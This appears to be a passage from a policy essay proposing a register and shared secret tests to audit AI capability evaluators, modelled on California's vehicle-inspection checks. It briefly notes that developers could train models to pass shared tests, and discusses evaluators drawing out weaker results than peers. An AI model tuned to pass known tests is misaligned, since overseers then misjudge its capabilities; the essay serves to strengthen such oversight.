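California compares each station's failures with those expected for similar cars. A similar comparison for AI would require evaluators to run some tests in common, report how much effort they made to draw out each capability, and send the results to a central register. The register could also record later incidents, so that researchers could see which evaluators had missed warning signs.

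The shared tests would have to stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. Officials would also have to replace them as models improved, which would make results from different years harder to compare. The software industry group BSA has warned that state designation of evaluators could favour particular methods before the field has matured, and compulsory shared tests would carry the same risk. Evaluators could reduce that risk by spending only a small part of their time on the shared tests and the rest on methods they choose.

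Even with good records, at six models a year it could take several years to tell a lenient evaluator from one that had happened to test safer models. A register that recorded individual tasks instead of overall verdicts would provide many more observations. It could show that one evaluator regularly got weaker results from the same model on the same tasks than others did. Officials could use that pattern to decide which evaluations to repeat first, though it would not prove that the evaluator was trying to please a client.
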